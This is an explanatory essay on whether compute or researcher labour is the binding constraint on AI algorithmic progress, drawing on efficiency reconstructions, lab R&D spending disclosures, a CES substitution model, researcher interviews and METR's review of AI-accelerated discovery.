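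For a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed the total like this:

352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The factors are rounded. Since gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by logarithms. On that basis, the first two factors account for 88 percent of the total. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which may be due to better data or errors in the estimates.

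The errors could be large. The biggest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent years tuning large transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs, which may make the LSTM look worse than it would with equal tuning.

If the reconstruction is roughly right, labs with little compute gained much less from the field's best ideas, and might not have recognised them. The 2020 advice was wrong partly because researchers had based it on small models. Compute therefore limits the discovery of ideas as well as their use. But researchers still had to come up with the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, and a lab with 2023's chips but no transformer would have wasted nearly all of its compute.

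The contribution of the transformer's inventors is better judged by comparing the transformer with the next-best network, which the field would have used without them, than with the LSTM. That network was perhaps ConvS2S, which took about three times as much training compute as the smaller of the two original transformers. The gap may have widened with scale, but nobody seems to have measured it.

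### The cost of testing an idea

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measured how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining improvements that went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the compute used in the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The table gives four of them. For comparison, eight H100 chips can do roughly 8,000 trillion operations per second.

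| Idea | What it does | Total compute (FLOP) | Speed of the chips (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Relates all the words in a text to one another in parallel | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less traffic to memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Splits the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

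About half of the 36 ideas took no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. About half, though not always the same ones, needed no more than eight H100 chips. Nine required almost no arithmetic, because they did the same calculation faster and researchers could check the result without training a whole model. ZeRO is one of these nine, but testing it still took hundreds of chips for a short time.

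These totals leave out failed experiments, which papers rarely report. If researchers had ten failures for every success, and each experiment used the same amount of compute, the real total would be 11 times as high. Barnett also couldn't count later work that showed an idea still worked in a large model, or anything that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have used it more carefully.

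Barnett disagrees with Gundlach and colleagues less than it seems, because Barnett counts each idea once, however useful it was, while Gundlach and colleagues weight ideas by how much compute each saved. The transformer fits both accounts. Its inventors tested it on a single machine with eight chips, but it saved the most compute years later, in training runs hundreds of times larger than all the inventors' experiments combined.

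Cheap first tests weaken the claim that compute is the only scarce input. If thousands of university groups could have afforded to test the transformer in 2017 and only one team did, the others lacked the idea or the conviction to try it. But first tests may be getting more expensive. The compute used to test new ideas has grown about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the typical idea that needs much computation to take about 10²⁴ FLOP and roughly 1,000 H100s by 2028.

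### What labs spend on experiments

Labs now use far more compute to search for good training methods than to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that were never released. The estimate relies on projections that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended.

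Two Chinese labs disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) used these disclosures to make the same calculation for both labs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Lab | Period | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
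| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A lab that copies the leaders already knows what works, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on Hailuo, a video generator whose training costs Denain and Wu could estimate only roughly. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent. So even followers seem to do a lot of their own experimenting, more than simple copying would require.

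Labs would spend heavily on experiments if compute were the bottleneck, but they would also do so if they had many plausible ideas and few people who could tell which would work. Spending figures therefore can't show which explanation is right. If better judgement had let OpenAI avoid a tenth of its unreleased work, it would have saved about $450 million in 2024.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example of a lab doing well with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and offers a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, ten times as much. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the reinforcement learning added little compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the ratio could easily be anywhere from 2.5 to 12.5.

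R1's mixture-of-experts design explains part of the gap. DeepSeek also had o1 as an example, and R1 matched it in math but not on broader tests. R1 therefore shows that a skilled follower can make up for a large shortage of compute on a particular task. The estimate leaves out the experiments that a pioneer needs, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek could have reached that performance first with so little compute.

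### Whether researchers and compute can replace each other

How much a lab loses from a shortage of compute depends on whether extra researchers can make up for it. They might design better experiments and so need fewer of them. But if every idea needs a large test, extra researchers will only lengthen the queue for chips. Economists often describe such cases with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

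output = (½ · researchers^ρ + ½ · compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. Suppose a lab hires until it has ten times as many researchers but gets no more chips. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(½ · 1/10 + ½), or 1.8. If σ is 2, ρ is ½ and output is (½ · √10 + ½)², or 4.3. The table gives the results for other changes in staff. (At σ = 1 the formula reduces to the square root of researchers times compute.)

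| Researchers, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as many | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Twice as many | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Ten times as many | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as many | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on output. At σ = 0.5, even a million times as many researchers would not quite double output. People who call compute the bottleneck usually have something like this in mind. But a low elasticity also makes losing researchers more damaging, as the first row shows. A lab that lost nine-tenths of its researchers would keep 43 percent of its output if σ were 2, but only 18 percent if σ were 0.5. Proof that compute was a bottleneck would therefore be evidence both that hiring more researchers achieves little and that a lab's current researchers are hard to do without.

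The evidence on σ is poor. The main attempt to measure it, by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, used data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If labs shift their spending strongly towards whichever input becomes cheaper, the two inputs are good substitutes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the attempt inconclusive.

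They obtained two very different estimates of σ. When they measured compute in ordinary operations, σ was 2.58. Chips had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and labs had responded by using far more compute per researcher. When they measured compute by the number of experiments a lab could run at the size of its largest model, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is close enough to zero that the difference could be statistical error, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. By this measure, compute had become more expensive because frontier models had grown so quickly, yet labs spent a larger share of their budgets on it.

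The estimates conflict because nobody knows how large an experiment has to be to give reliable results. If small tests predict how a large model will behave, cheaper chips let researchers run more experiments. If only nearly full-sized tests are reliable, each new generation of models makes research more expensive. Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the second view, but they had to assume that every lab's research compute was a fixed multiple of its training compute. This assumption keeps the number of full-sized experiments constant, which could badly distort the result.

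Trends over time also don't show whether compute is the scarcer input, because staff and compute have grown together and faster progress could be due to either. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff numbers at frontier labs have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold a year.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs should randomly vary how many researchers and chips each team gets. It would be easier to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. But doubling may be too small a change to distinguish between values of σ. In the table, twice the researchers yield 1.33 times the output when σ is 0.5 and 1.46 times when it is 2, and few managers could judge their team's prospects that precisely. A tenfold change would be far more informative, but few labs would let a team try it.

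### What AI researchers expect

People who run these experiments mostly think that compute would limit their progress. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much research labour, but its supply of chips for experiments would keep growing only at the usual rate.

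Most of the five said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said their research already had a backlog of jobs waiting for chips. The five guessed that progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were. If progress rises in proportion to research output, the CES function with equal weights gives a doubling when σ is 0.5 and a twentyfold increase when σ is about 0.93. Their guesses therefore imply that compute and labour are complements, though only slightly at the top of the range.

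They disagreed about how much better judgement would help. One thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the rest, so better choices could bring large gains. Another called choosing experiments a crucial skill but said many people were already very good at it. The second view counts directly against the idea that key researchers are scarce. If the first is right, and only a few people can recognise the best experiments in advance, those people would be extremely valuable.

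Whether labour or compute is scarcer also depends on the type of work. Small experiments take more time to program than to run, so extra labour would speed them up a great deal. One interviewee said that fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use, is limited more by talent than by compute. But some methods that fail in small models succeed in large ones, so researchers can't discover that they work through small experiments alone. For example, training on human ratings may not have improved GPT-2, even though it works well with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

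The interviewers spoke to only five people, all of whom they already knew, so the sample is small and unrepresentative. They also asked only about a vast increase in labour, not about what would happen if a lab lost its best researchers.

### When AI systems do the research

The 900-fold scenario was hypothetical in 2024, but labs now use their own models for a growing share of research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the research compute it used to run coding models for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claimed in its stock-market filing that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI. If compute can supply research labour, it could become the scarce input even for work that used to depend on people.

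It is hard to measure how far this has gone. Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates. Technical workers in one survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

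They also calculated how helpful AI would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any extra people or chips. By their rough estimate, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research 15 percent more productive. Claude models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, so even a fourfold improvement in productivity over that period is only 9 percent per point (1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4). The gain per point has been rising, so newer models may well add more than this average.

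AI may also change which people are scarce. Suppose a project takes two months of deciding what to try and ten months of programming. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes three months, and deciding takes up two-thirds of the time instead of a sixth. Researchers who choose well would then matter more, and those who mainly write code would matter less. That advantage won't last if AI systems also become better than people at choosing what to try, as Anthropic's comparison suggests they might.

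In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a review of public records for signs of faster progress. It found a very uneven pattern. Discoveries of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six flaws in all of 2025 and 39 from January to early August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too, although the evidence was less clear. The review came out before the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and the other major proofs of that autumn.

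Progress in algorithmic efficiency had not clearly sped up in any of the seven records METR examined. One comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware, which closely resembles AI labs' pretraining research. AI systems had made five of the recorded improvements, a fairly small share of the total. Another of the seven, the theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices, has changed completely since METR's analysis because OpenAI found the exact answer.

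A shortage of chips for experiments probably doesn't explain the slow progress in these contests. In one of them, entrants train an image-recognition network on a single chip, and the record is about two seconds, so anyone can test thousands of ideas a day. If quick experiments that need little compute and plentiful AI labour were enough, progress should have been fastest here. Good ideas may still be hard to find, or there may be little room left for improvement.

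Public records may also leave out most of what labs are doing. METR thought it quite plausible that labs were finding more efficient methods at an increasing rate and keeping them secret. Anthropic has made its public Claude Fable 5 model less helpful with requests about building frontier models, so people outside the lab may have weaker AI help with this research than people inside it.
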